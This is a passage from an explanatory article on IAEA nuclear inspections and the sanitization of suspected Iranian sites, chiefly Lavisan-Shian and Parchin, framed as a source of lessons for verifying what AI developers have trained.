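# Cleaning nuclear sites before inspection: what can be erased, what remains, and the lessons for AI verification

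## Nuclear inspections and the evidence they depend on

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, tries to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material and uses it only for peaceful purposes. The inspectors' evidence is mostly physical: weighed uranium, sealed containers, camera footage and, since the 1990s, dust. At several places in Iran where the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work, crews knocked down buildings, scraped off soil and replaced walls before inspectors could take samples. The IAEA calls this sanitization, and part of the long dispute over Iran's nuclear past concerns what the crews removed. People who want to check what AI developers have trained face a related difficulty, since the developers hold most of the evidence.

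### What safeguards promise

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The objective in the model agreement is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful uses to weapons or to unknown purposes, and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' NPT briefing book, 2026).

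The main method is bookkeeping. Operators divide their plants into "material balance areas" and record everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time they measure what is physically there, the inspectors verify the measurement, and the IAEA works out a difference:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

The book inventory is the last measured stock, adjusted for all changes recorded since. If a plant starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, its book inventory is 110 kg. If the next measurement finds 109.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and the inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. Seals and cameras back up the accounts. The model agreement also directs the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system, so even in an ordinary inspection much of the raw evidence comes from the inspected party,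 and the inspectors must test it.

All of these checks start from what the state declares. A workshop the state never reported has no recorded inventory to compare with a measurement, no cameras and no scheduled visits. A government could run a hidden project while the accounts at its declared plants balance.

The accounts sometimes reveal hidden work indirectly, when someone has taken material from a declared stock. In 2011 the IAEA found a possible discrepancy of several kilograms at a Tehran laboratory where Iran had made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. In 2014 it judged the discrepancy to be within measurement uncertainty, but in May 2024 it told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing amount. Reaching that conclusion took 13 years, and the discrepancy did not show where the material had gone. To find an undeclared location, inspectors need other information, such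 as satellite images, documents, or intelligence from member states. They generally need to take samples there to confirm that nuclear material was present.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997 to widen inspectors' legal powers. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. States that adopt it report far more about their nuclear industry and accept "complementary access", which means short-notice visits, including to places outside declared facilities.

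On paper, the notice periods are short. Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and include the reasons for the visit and the planned activities.

For undeclared locations, Article 5.c allows the IAEA to name any location in the country and ask to take environmental samples of air, water, vegetation, soil or surface dust there. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at adjacent locations or by other means. A state may also ask for managed access, which protects military or commercial secrets but must not stop the inspectors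 from resolving their question.

The total delay can be longer than 24 hours. When the IAEA has a question about an undeclared location, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before it asks to visit, unless it judges that the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. By the time a formal request arrives, the state may have known for months which place interests the inspectors. The IAEA raised questions about a group of undeclared locations in Iran in 2019. According to the International Crisis Group, inspectors gained access to two of them after an agreement of 26 August 2020.

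A protocol also has to be in operation. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021. In February 2012, between those periods, the IAEA first asked to visit the particular building it suspected at Parchin, a military complex southeast of Tehran. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have made no complementary access visits anywhere in Iran since February 2021, and until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material.

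Inspectors have since lost most of their access to declared sites too. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had let no inspectors into the facilities that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025, and that the only inspections of the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

### From a wall to a laboratory

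The idea of sampling dust came from cloths that carried contamination from a destroyed nuclear facility. Analysts found the whole range of uranium on them, from depleted to highly enriched, and the IAEA realised that it could learn about a plant's history from rags. Inspectors assume that cleaning always leaves something behind. Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where a speck of dust remains however hard one scrubs.

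A swipe is a cotton cloth, 10 centimetres square, that an inspector rubs over a surface. Staff in a clean room pack the cloths into kits with two pairs of latex gloves and zip-lock bags. Inspectors keep the package sealed until they reach the spot they want to sample. According to Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (2022), they first swipe their own clothing, so that the laboratory can recognise particles they carried in from another plant. They then work in pairs, with one person handling the used cloths and the other looking after the equipment.

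Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA verification official, described the next steps in a 2015 article for the Arms Control Association. The inspectors wipe walls, doors, floors, cracks, machinery and drains, and put the cloths back in their plastic bags. They collect at least three or four bags of samples at each location, seal them on the spot, and send them to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there replace the labels with codes so that the analysts do not know which site a cloth came from. At least two laboratories then examine the samples separately, and Rauf writes that their results must match before they count as a finding, positive or negative.

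The bags, seals and codes protect the chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held a sample from collection to analysis. Without that record, a laboratory could describe the uranium on a cloth in detail, but nobody would know whether the cloth had touched the wall being sampled.

The laboratories use two kinds of analysis. In bulk analysis, which takes three to four weeks per sample, technicians dissolve the whole swipe and measure how much uranium and plutonium it held and the average mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). In particle analysis, they lift microscopic grains off the swipe and measure the isotopes in single grains, usually within a few days. Particle analysis matters most for old or cleaned sites, because one enriched grain among thousands of ordinary ones may not show up in an average. The IAEA says it can detect nuclear material weighing less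 than a trillionth of a gram.

Uranium occurs naturally in soil and rock, so finding some proves little. Inspectors look for anthropogenic uranium, which is uranium whose chemistry, shape or isotopes show that people have processed it. The isotopes are the clearest sign. In nature about 0.7 per cent of uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so a grain with clearly more or less than that has been through an enrichment process. Uranium-236 is another sign, because it forms in reactors and is almost absent from ore. A grain with natural isotopes can still be anthropogenic if its chemical composition and form show that it came from a chemical plant.

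Such a finding shows that processed uranium reached the place the inspector wiped, but not who brought it, how it got there or how much there once was. A contaminated container or a visitor's boots could have carried it in, and Iran has attributed the contamination at the disputed locations to sabotage or a malicious act. The number and variety of particles therefore matter, because several distinct types of altered uranium are harder to explain away than one or two stray particles.

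### Sanitization and the work that resembles it

Sanitization means removing or covering evidence of past activity at a site before inspectors see it, whether by demolition, soil removal, washing or refurbishment. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA describes "extensive sanitization and levelling" at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran that crews razed. It says another visit would have no "verification value", meaning that nothing inspectors could expect to find there would change their judgement much.

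Decommissioning differs from cleaning a site before inspection, though both can leave an empty building. Under the Additional Protocol, a facility counts as decommissioned once the structures and equipment essential for its use have been removed or made inoperable, so that it can no longer be used to handle nuclear material. The IAEA knows the facility existed and keeps the right to visit and confirm its status. It also holds records of what passed through the facility, so most of the evidence of past work is on file before dismantling starts.

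Inspectors are also familiar with routine decontamination. Plants that handle uranium wash floors and scrub equipment to protect their workers. At a declared plant this hinders inspectors little, because they also have material accounts and earlier samples. In an undeclared workshop, the same cleaning may remove the only physical evidence.

Ordinary building work is especially hard to distinguish from a cleanup. In satellite images, an excavator removing contaminated soil looks much like one preparing a car park. Inspectors have to argue from circumstances. They consider whether the work began soon after they asked to visit, whether it concentrated on the building they had named, and whether the owner can produce plans and a reason that fits them. Parchin became the test case for this kind of argument.

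The definition depends on what the work did to the evidence, whatever the motive. A contractor who innocently repaves a yard can destroy as much evidence as one ordered to hide something. Inspectors consider motive later, when they decide whether to hold the loss against the state.

### The AMAD Plan and six Iranian sites

Most of the disputed sites trace back to one alleged project. According to information that the IAEA had gathered by 2011 and set out in its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), work relevant to a nuclear explosive began in the late 1980s in departments of the Physics Research Centre, which stood at Lavisan-Shian. In the early 2000s, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the work became concentrated in a set of projects that the IAEA calls the AMAD Plan. These projects stopped in late 2003.

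Much of the later dispute rests on a statement in the same paragraph of the assessment, paragraph 22, that the work was fully recorded and that "equipment and work places were either cleaned or disposed of" so that little would remain to identify the work's sensitive nature. The IAEA presents this as information it received, much of it from member states, not as something its inspectors saw. If it is accurate, the clean-up was part of closing the project down, years before anyone asked to take swipe samples at most of these places. It would also mean that the project's managers kept its records while removing the physical evidence.

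Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated programme to develop a nuclear explosive, and specifically denied the existence of the AMAD Plan. It did confirm a significant proportion of what the IAEA knew about the organisations involved. The IAEA cautiously concluded in 2015 that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure "suitable for the coordination" of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive, and that some activities continued later without coordination. It had found no sign of an undeclared nuclear fuel cycle beyond the activities Iran had belatedly declared.

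Ten years later, in a confidential report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency concluded that three locations, and possibly others, had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s and used undeclared nuclear material in some of its activities. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) names the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. According to the IAEA, Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium ore, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2015 finding. The evidence gathered since then included dust from places that crews had already cleaned.

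The table lists the six sites whose clean-up has mattered most. Most of the dates and results come from the IAEA's 2015 and 2025 reports. Those for Kalaye Electric and the 2004 samples from Lavisan-Shian come from its 2003 and 2004 reports. The second column gives the IAEA's view of each site. Iran disputes most of it, but has admitted testing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Kalaye Electric.

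| Site | Past use, in the IAEA's view | Clean-up | Sampling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge testing | Between March and August 2003 | August 2003 | Enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched |
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and processing of uranium metal | 2003–04 | June 2004 | No nuclear material found |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for uranium conversion | 2004 | August 2020 | Anthropogenic uranium |
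| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment | From November 2018 | February 2019 | Several types of anthropogenic uranium, some enriched, some depleted |
| Marivan | Explosive experiments | From 2019, part of the site | September 2020 | Anthropogenic uranium, including depleted uranium |
| Parchin | Possible explosive experiments in a steel chamber | From February 2012 | September 2015 | Two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove use |

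Inspectors found processed uranium at five of the six sites, in one case about sixteen years after the demolition. This is not a success rate, because the IAEA chose these sites based on information it already had. A site that a state cleaned so early or so quietly that nobody named it would not appear in the table.

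## Lavisan-Shian: a site razed to the ground

Lavisan-Shian is the most extreme case among the six sites. When inspectors first visited in June 2004, they found no walls, floors or drains to wipe for samples, and laboratories found no nuclear material in their soil samples. In January 2022 the IAEA nevertheless told Iran that, in its assessment, people had drilled and chemically processed undeclared uranium metal there in 2003. The agency has never treated the clean samples as a reason to doubt that assessment.

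### From buildings to bare ground

The site lay in a north-eastern district of Tehran, near a military installation. It came to public notice in May 2003, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, named it. According to Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center* (2004), the group described it as a biological weapons centre that the Ministry of Defence had set up under the name Malek Ashtar University.

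A commercial satellite image from 11 August 2003 shows large buildings on the site. By 22 March 2004 the buildings were gone and the earth had been scraped. A third image was taken on 10 May. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) places the razing after November 2003, which leaves about four months for the demolition.

According to the IAEA's chronology, inspectors asked for access on 22 June 2004, three months after the satellite had photographed bare ground. Some press accounts reverse this order, including a 2006 Mail & Guardian article that said the Iranian authorities had destroyed the site after the IAEA asked to investigate it. Iran could still have expected a visit, because the opposition group had named the site and the IAEA had been uncovering other undeclared work in Iran throughout 2003.

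The date of the demolition also fits the clean-up that reportedly accompanied the closing of the AMAD Plan. A ministry that was ending a secret project while inspectors toured the country would have had reason to raze the site both to close down the project and to hide it from them, and satellite images cannot distinguish between these motives.

Delegates raised the site at the IAEA Board's June 2004 meeting, after the images had become public. Fox News' *Photos May Show New Iran Nuke Cover-Up* quoted an anonymous diplomat as saying, "It's vanishing now, so they need to look at it." Inspectors visited on 28 June, six days after their request. That was slower than the Additional Protocol's 24-hour standard, but the delay probably made little difference because the buildings had been gone for at least three months.

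### Iran's account of the site

On the day of the visit, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said Iran had told inspectors that the site had housed a military physics institute, which later became a biotechnology research centre (*IAEA Says Disputed Iranian Site Housed Military Research*, 2004). The institute was the Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989. Iran said the institute's purposes were "nuclear defence", presumably meaning protection against nuclear attack, and scientific advice to the Ministry of Defence.

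Iran gave the IAEA a list of eleven activities at the centre but, citing security, refused to list the equipment. It also said that nobody there had handled nuclear material or done any work related to the nuclear fuel cycle. Without an equipment list, inspectors could not ask to see each item and note which were missing, and the IAEA later had to work out from other information what the centre had owned.

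Iran said that the ministry had dismantled the site to return the land to the Municipality of Tehran. But Hassan Rowhani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator at the time, told Radio Farda and other media that the municipality itself had razed the buildings to make a public park. The site did become a park, which Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on weapons verification, identified as Kowsar Park. The blog said the stated reason for the handover was a dispute between the ministry and the municipality.

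The park supports Iran's account of where the land went. It is much weaker evidence of why crews cleared the site when they did, since a city can turn contaminated land into a park as easily as clean land, and the ministry could have used a real ownership dispute to carry out a demolition it wanted anyway. American officials had no doubts about the motive. Kenneth Brill, the former US ambassador to the IAEA, accused Iran of using "the wrecking ball and bulldozer" to sanitize the site before inspectors came.

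### Did inspectors take samples?

Sources conflict on whether environmental sampling was possible at Lavisan-Shian. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) states that the sanitization was so thorough that "no environmental sampling was possible". If so, there would be no laboratory result from the site.

The evidence from 2004 is against them. ElBaradei told Reuters, in an interview published by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, "We went there today and we took environmental samples." Iran Watch's entry on the site, last revised in October 2004, also records that samples were taken. In a later Reuters report, published by Gulf News, a Vienna-based diplomat said the samples had "come back negative so far". The IAEA's 2004 reports give the same result.

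Albright and his co-authors may have meant that no useful sampling was possible, which is much easier to defend. The inspectors could take soil samples, but they could not swipe the room where someone might have worked with uranium, because the room no longer existed.

### The soil and the rubble

The United States accused Iran of removing a substantial amount of topsoil and rubble and laying new soil over the site. If that is right, inspectors who sampled the surface may have tested soil from somewhere else, which would limit what the samples could reveal. A diplomat close to the IAEA disputed the accusation, telling Reuters that inspections on the ground had produced no proof that anyone had removed soil.

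These statements conflict less than they seem to. One would expect no proof on the ground whether crews had carefully replaced the soil or had never removed it. The satellite images suggest removal, since several people who studied them described scraped earth, but it is hard to tell from above whether a site has lost half a metre of soil or a bulldozer has only levelled it. In its later descriptions of the site, the IAEA did not say how much soil had gone.

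Somebody removed the centre's walls and floors, the surfaces most likely to have held particles. According to Albright and colleagues, who do not say where this debris went, Iran refused to give the IAEA access to it. The debris would have been hard to sample, since crews would have mixed material from different rooms and perhaps from other buildings, but a particle of processed uranium in it would still have been evidence about the site. The refusal therefore hindered the inspectors more than the condition of the ground did.

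The clean samples also affected the IAEA's legal authority. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), the agency explained that its authority to investigate possible weapons work is limited without some link to nuclear material. It had therefore sought Iran's cooperation at defence sites, including Lavisan, "as a matter of transparency". A single particle of processed uranium in the soil would have supplied that link, and inspectors might then have been able to insist on cooperation instead of requesting it.

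Even so, the IAEA did not treat the site as cleared. In the same report, it said it had seen nothing unusual in the buildings it visited at two other defence sites, Kolahdouz and Parchin, and that samples from them had shown no nuclear material. Its only comment on Lavisan was that it was still assessing the information and waiting for more.

### The body counters and the trailer

The more promising evidence was equipment that had been moved off the site before demolition began. ElBaradei had said that inspectors would go on to look at "relevant equipment" elsewhere in the country. Iran showed them two whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person's body, and a trailer that it said had housed one of them. Inspectors took samples from all three.

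Arms Control Wonk explained that the counters aroused suspicion because workplaces that handle nuclear material need them, and almost any site that needs one ought to be on the IAEA's list. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since hospitals and universities also use such machines and a centre for "nuclear defence" would have had an obvious use for them. Canberra Industries, an American manufacturer, reportedly sold one of the two to a university or hospital in the early 1990s under a US export licence. ElBaradei confirmed that a counter had probably come from the United States.

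Iran had also chosen what to show, and the inspectors had only its word that this trailer was the one that had stood at Lavisan-Shian. Years might have passed between the machines' last use there and the inspectors' visit, with no record of who had moved or cleaned them. A clean sample from the trailer would therefore have proved little about the centre.

### The vacuum equipment

The IAEA had more success when it drew up its own list. Since 2004 it had been asking about the Physics Research Centre's attempts to buy dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. Some could have been used for enriching uranium or for conversion, the chemical processing that comes before enrichment. In January 2006 inspectors gave Iran a list of high-vacuum equipment the centre had bought and asked to see and sample it in place. Iran showed them some of the items at a technical university in Tehran,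 which they sampled.

They also asked to interview the centre's former head, a professor at the same university. Iran refused in January but made him available on 26 February. He said he had used his expertise, his connections and his office's resources at the centre to buy equipment for the university, and that as far as he knew the vacuum equipment had been meant for its physics department. Iran added that the department had used it for vacuum coating, which deposits thin films on surfaces, and now used it in nanotechnology.

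Diplomats told reporters in 2006 that laboratories had found microscopic particles of highly enriched uranium in swabs from the vacuum pumps, Ynet reported. Vacuum pumps are ordinary laboratory equipment, but centrifuge enrichment plants also need them. A senior UN official said the uranium was not enriched enough for weapons.

This finding does not establish that evidence survived the demolition, for two reasons. First, it is unclear whether the pumps were ever at Lavisan-Shian. Press reports said they were there before the demolition, but the centre's former head said it had only handled the purchase. Second, the source of the particles is uncertain. A diplomat quoted in the Mail & Guardian said it was unclear whether they were "contamination from centrifuges that had been previously found" or something new. Iran had bought used centrifuge parts from a foreign supply network, and inspectors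 had already found enriched particles on those parts and in several places where Iran had kept them. By February 2006 the IAEA thought its results, on balance, supported Iran's claim that most of the highly enriched uranium had come from abroad.

Iran first replied that nobody had acquired or used the equipment for nuclear work, and that it was investigating how particles could have got there. It eventually said that they had come from the imported centrifuge parts. In February 2008 the IAEA judged this explanation not inconsistent with its data and regarded the question as no longer outstanding. When the IAEA found enriched and depleted particles at Turquzabad more than a decade later, it referred to the 2008 finding and noted that the new particles resembled earlier ones "originating from imported centrifuge components".

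"Not inconsistent" is a weak form of agreement. The IAEA had an account that fitted the particles and no evidence strong enough to reject it. The samples showed that the pumps had touched enriched uranium, or something that carried it, but did not clarify what work had been done at Lavisan-Shian.

### Why the inspectors did not go back

Lavisan-Shian came into question again in 2019, although the IAEA did not at first know that it was the site involved. According to the agency, it had indications that someone had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal somewhere in Iran in 2003. It sent Iran questions and supporting documents, including photographs, but got no reply. Further analysis of its information then led it to Lavisan-Shian.

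The IAEA decided against visiting the site again. Sixteen years had passed, the buildings were gone, and a city park covered the ground. *Iran Defies the IAEA* (June 2020) described the site as so thoroughly razed that the agency thought another visit not worthwhile. In February 2021 the IAEA repeated that a visit would have no verification value.

Razing a building can make later sampling much less informative. Suppose inspectors think it 80 per cent likely that someone used uranium in a certain building, and that samples from the intact building would reveal such use nine times in ten. Out of 100 such buildings, 80 would have held uranium, and 8 of those would still test clean, along with the 20 that never held any. A clean result would therefore cut the probability from 80 per cent to 8 in 28, or about 29 per cent. If crews had razed the building and samples would reveal the uranium only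 one time in twenty, 76 of the 80 buildings that had held uranium would test clean. A clean result would then leave the probability at 76 in 96, or about 79 per cent, one point lower than before the visit.

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any site where the chance of detection is very low. Inspectors would learn a great deal from a positive result, but they would be very unlikely to get one, with about 4 chances in 100 in this example. They would probably get a clean result, which would add almost nothing to what they knew. It might even do harm, because a government could present it to the public as proof that nothing had happened.

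The results from Varamin raise a serious objection to the IAEA's decision not to sample Lavisan-Shian again. Crews had largely demolished Varamin in the same period, yet samples taken there in August 2020 contained anthropogenic uranium. The agency had made its decision before those results came in, but it did not change its view afterwards. This was probably partly because it had already sampled Lavisan-Shian a few months after the demolition and found nothing. The scale of the work may have mattered too. The IAEA thinks the Varamin plant ran for several years, whereas at Lavisan-Shian it suspected the drilling of at least one metal disc. Both explanations are inferences, since the agency did not publish a comparison of the two sites. A few swipes or soil cores in 2020 would have taken little effort compared with the years of argument that followed, and the Varamin results are at least some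 reason to think the IAEA should have tried them.

Inspectors looked for the drilled disc at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, a declared facility where Iran had produced similar discs and the remaining metal was under IAEA seal. If the disc was there, the agency could at least account for it. A check in September 2020 was inconclusive. After another in November 2021, the IAEA reported that it had not found the disc but could not exclude that someone had melted it down and recast it, making it part of the declared stock.

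In January 2022 the IAEA gave Iran its assessment that workers at Lavisan-Shian had drilled at least one of ten available uranium discs in 2003 to produce metallic flakes, and had chemically processed the flakes at least twice. The ten discs weighed about 10 kilograms in total. Iran had declared neither the activity nor the material used in it. The IAEA based its assessment on documents, photographs and uranium accounts, which the demolition crews could not reach. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA added in 2025 that the uranium went into neutron sources, small devices that release a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon.

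### "No longer outstanding" and "resolved"

In the same month, the IAEA told Iran that it had no more questions about Lavisan-Shian and that the issue was "no longer outstanding at that stage". The agency had just accused Iran of using undeclared uranium at the site, and it closed the matter even though Iran had not answered its questions. The statement therefore did not clear Iran, though an ordinary reader might think it did.

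In February 2025 the IAEA explained more fully why further efforts were "unlikely to prove fruitful". Iran was not providing information, the location had been levelled and sanitized after the work took place, and too much time had passed. These obstacles kept inspectors from learning more, but they were not evidence that Iran had been telling the truth. The agency added that its technical assessment of what had happened at Lavisan-Shian "remains unchanged".

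An issue is resolved when inspectors have an explanation that accounts for the evidence and have been able to check it. In its 2004 report, for example, the IAEA described its investigation of small uranium conversion experiments that Iran had carried out between 1981 and 1993. It concluded that Iran's statements about the experiments' scope, equipment and amounts of material were consistent with what the agency had found.

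The same report also describes an earlier decision similar to the one on Lavisan-Shian. Inspectors had found uranium contamination in a room under the roof of the Tehran Research Reactor, and Iran blamed a leaking bottle. The agency still considered this "not technically plausible" when it stopped pursuing the matter, and said it could resume only if new information became available.

The IAEA has since used "no longer outstanding" for cases with quite different endings. For the vacuum equipment, it had an explanation that fitted the data. For the uranium particles at Marivan, which it stopped pursuing in 2023, Iran had offered a possible explanation. The agency did not change its view that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there. For Lavisan-Shian, it had no explanation. The phrase means that the agency no longer lists a question as open, and the accompanying assessment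 gives the inspectors' view.

In March 2022, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for settling the remaining questions about Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. That June, the Board of Governors expressed "profound concern" about those three locations but not about Lavisan-Shian. Iran had left inspectors no surfaces or rubble to sample at Lavisan-Shian and had not answered their questions, yet that file was the first to be closed. The files on Varamin and Turquzabad, where particles had survived, were still open in February 2025. A government that compared these cases could conclude that demolishing a site thoroughly is to its advantage.

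The benefit has limits, because the IAEA could still use its findings after closing the issue, and it did so in its report of May 2025. Albright and colleagues point out that the agency stated explicitly in that report that "no longer outstanding" does not mean "resolved". Iran maintains that it has declared all its nuclear material and activities. The IAEA still cannot say whether the uranium from Lavisan-Shian was used up, was mixed into declared stock or remains unaccounted for.

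## Parchin: telling a clean-up from construction

At Lavisan-Shian, crews cleared the ground before inspectors asked to see it, and nobody disputes that they razed the buildings. At Parchin, the work began after the IAEA had named a building. Iran then kept inspectors out for more than three and a half years while commercial satellites photographed the site. The main building was never demolished, and analysts who studied the same images disagreed about whether Iran was destroying evidence or renovating an old workshop. The most persistent critic of the clean-up explanation doubted that the building had ever held anything worth destroying.

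### The suspected chamber

Parchin is a military explosives works that covers about 40 square kilometres. In November 2011 the IAEA (2011) reported that, according to member states, Iran had installed a large steel vessel there in 2000 and put up a building around it. The vessel was allegedly for hydrodynamic experiments, in which conventional explosives compress metal so violently that it flows like a liquid. Weapon designers use these experiments to check whether an explosion will compress a bomb's core evenly, substituting another heavy metal for the core. The IAEA called such experiments "strong indicators of possible weapon development".

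The agency said it had confirmed the vessel's date and some of its dimensions from independent evidence, and that the vessel was designed to contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosive. Part of that evidence was a publication by a foreign expert who was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. News reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist. According to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011), he firmly denied helping to build such a chamber. Iran confirmed that the expert had been there but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds made with explosives.

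Explosive chambers can be used for both diamond synthesis and nuclear weapons experiments, which is one reason the dispute over Parchin lasted so long. Danilenko's 2003 book on diamond synthesis describes a cylinder 19 metres long and 4.6 metres wide, built for blasts of up to 70 kilograms, with a 700-tonne block of reinforced concrete around its middle. Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and Coughlin (2015), in *Modifications at the Parchin Site*, noted that these figures resemble media descriptions of the Parchin chamber.

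Iran had already let the IAEA visit Parchin twice in 2005, after a member state alleged explosive tests there, possibly with nuclear material. The inspectors chose areas of interest from the satellite images they had at the time, and none included the building that later came under suspicion. They found nothing relevant. Iran's conditions for the first visit also forced them to choose one of several sections of the complex, according to *Taking Stock and Moving Forward* (Albright and Avagyan 2013).

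Iran has since maintained that the IAEA adequately inspected Parchin in 2005. But the complex has hundreds of buildings, and a clean result from a few of them is little evidence about the rest. The IAEA did not identify the vessel's suspected location until March 2011, and told Iran the location in January 2012.

### What satellites recorded from 2012 to 2015

The IAEA (2012) reported in August 2012 that satellite images from February 2005 to January 2012 show virtually no activity at or near the building. The agency asked for access to it in February 2012. *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* (Albright and Avagyan, 2012) dates the first signs of a possible clean-up to an image of 9 April.

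By May, according to the IAEA, crews had demolished five other buildings or structures and removed fences, power lines and all the paved roads. Images from June show liquid running from the main building. An object beside it on 7 June had moved to the next building south by 21 June, and traces of liquid then appeared there. Albright and Avagyan suggested that the object might be a water tank that crews were using to wash one building after another. In August, covers hid the main building.

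The IAEA (2012) gave its fullest list of the changes at Parchin in November. Large amounts of liquid had run off from the main building over a prolonged period, and crews had removed its external pipework and rearranged the water and electricity supply. They had scraped earth from more than 25 hectares in and around the location, then dug deeper at the location itself and laid new earth. In August the IAEA had expected the work to hamper its verification significantly, but in November it said the work would have "seriously undermined" verification.

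By then rebuilding had begun. An image from 17 January 2013 shows one demolished building rebuilt, a new perimeter almost finished, and what look like foundations for another building. During 2012, crews had modified or replaced the roofs and walls of the main building and the northernmost one. By August 2013 they had asphalted large parts of the site.

After a few quiet months, building material, debris and run-off appeared in front of several buildings during 2014. An image from 31 January 2015 shows gravel or recycled asphalt near the northernmost building, which Albright and colleagues interpreted as preparation for more paving.

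One reason for the long delay was a disagreement over terms. Iran wanted to settle the IAEA's questions in a fixed order and close each one after the agreed step, such as a visit. The IAEA would not promise in advance to close a question, because a visit might raise new ones. They agreed on a procedure in July 2015, alongside Iran's nuclear deal with six world powers. The Washington Times (2015) reported that images from around that time show what may be a bulldozer or steamroller, moved containers, and two new structures that appeared between late May and early June. In August the IAEA noted vehicles, equipment and an apparent extension built since May, according to Ynet's *IAEA: Iran may have built extension at disputed military site*.

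### The argument for a clean-up

The argument that this was a clean-up rests mostly on timing. The site had been idle for seven years, and demolition was under way within about three months of the IAEA telling Iran which building it wanted to see. If the Iranian military rebuilt a disused compound like this one once every twenty years, the chance of work starting by coincidence in any given three-month period would be about one in eighty. The figure is only illustrative, but it shows why few people outside Iran accepted that the work was unrelated to the request.

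Timing alone does not show what the work was for. A weapons factory expecting foreign inspectors might hide conventional secrets, such as the layout of a production line or the explosives it handles. It might also tidy up, or rebuild the compound to make a political point. In each case the work would start soon after the request for access, as it would if the aim were to remove nuclear evidence.

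The crews' work narrows the possibilities somewhat, because they removed, replaced or possibly washed the kinds of surfaces that inspectors swipe. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that Albright heads, argued that washing the inside of a contaminated building risks spreading contamination to the ground outside, so the soil would then have to be removed. This accounts for both the liquid and the digging that followed it.

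Each of these steps also has an ordinary explanation. Builders use water to mix concrete and keep down dust, they strip old pipework before replacing it, and they scrape the ground before laying asphalt. The images do not show what the liquid was or whether it had touched uranium. Albright and Avagyan wrote in 2013 that they could not establish why Iran had demolished two of the buildings. Their view that Iran was cleaning the site depended on the pattern as a whole and on what Iran had done earlier at Lavisan-Shian and Kalaye Electric.

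### Robert Kelley's objections

The most detailed challenge came from Robert Kelley, who had worked on nuclear intelligence and remote sensing at the Los Alamos National Laboratory and the US Department of Energy, and who later wrote about Parchin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). His first objection, made in June in *Kelley on Parchin* (Kelley, 2012), was that almost all of the alleged digging lay outside the compound's fence. One patch looked to him like foundations for a new structure. Another still had bushes that had been there for over ten years, and a third had been used for dumping earth since at least March 2000. The ground next to the test building, where any stray uranium would have fallen, was untouched.

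Part of this was soon out of date. The image of 21 June showed that the roads inside the perimeter were gone and that earth-moving had heavily altered the layout. Kelley had left open whether a new structure would follow, and by January 2013 there were signs of one, though apparently not on the plot he had pointed to.

In SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, published that month, Kelley made a narrower claim. He accepted that Iran had bulldozed about 25 hectares, but said this included levelling old piles of dirt in a field 500 metres north of the building. To the west of the building, crews had removed some parking pads and otherwise left the ground alone. Uranium dust would have settled there too, so he thought the pattern pointed to construction rather than a clean-up.

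The terrain weakens this argument a little. The building's west wall stands against a rocky hillside, so there was less soil to remove on that side and no obvious place for a road. But dust settles on rock too, and a crew determined to remove every trace would have had to remove it. The untouched hillside is evidence against a thorough clean-up, though it does not rule out a partial one. Iran had done partial work before. According to Albright and Avagyan, crews at Kalaye Electric thoroughly rebuilt one building but left the ventilation system in another as it was.

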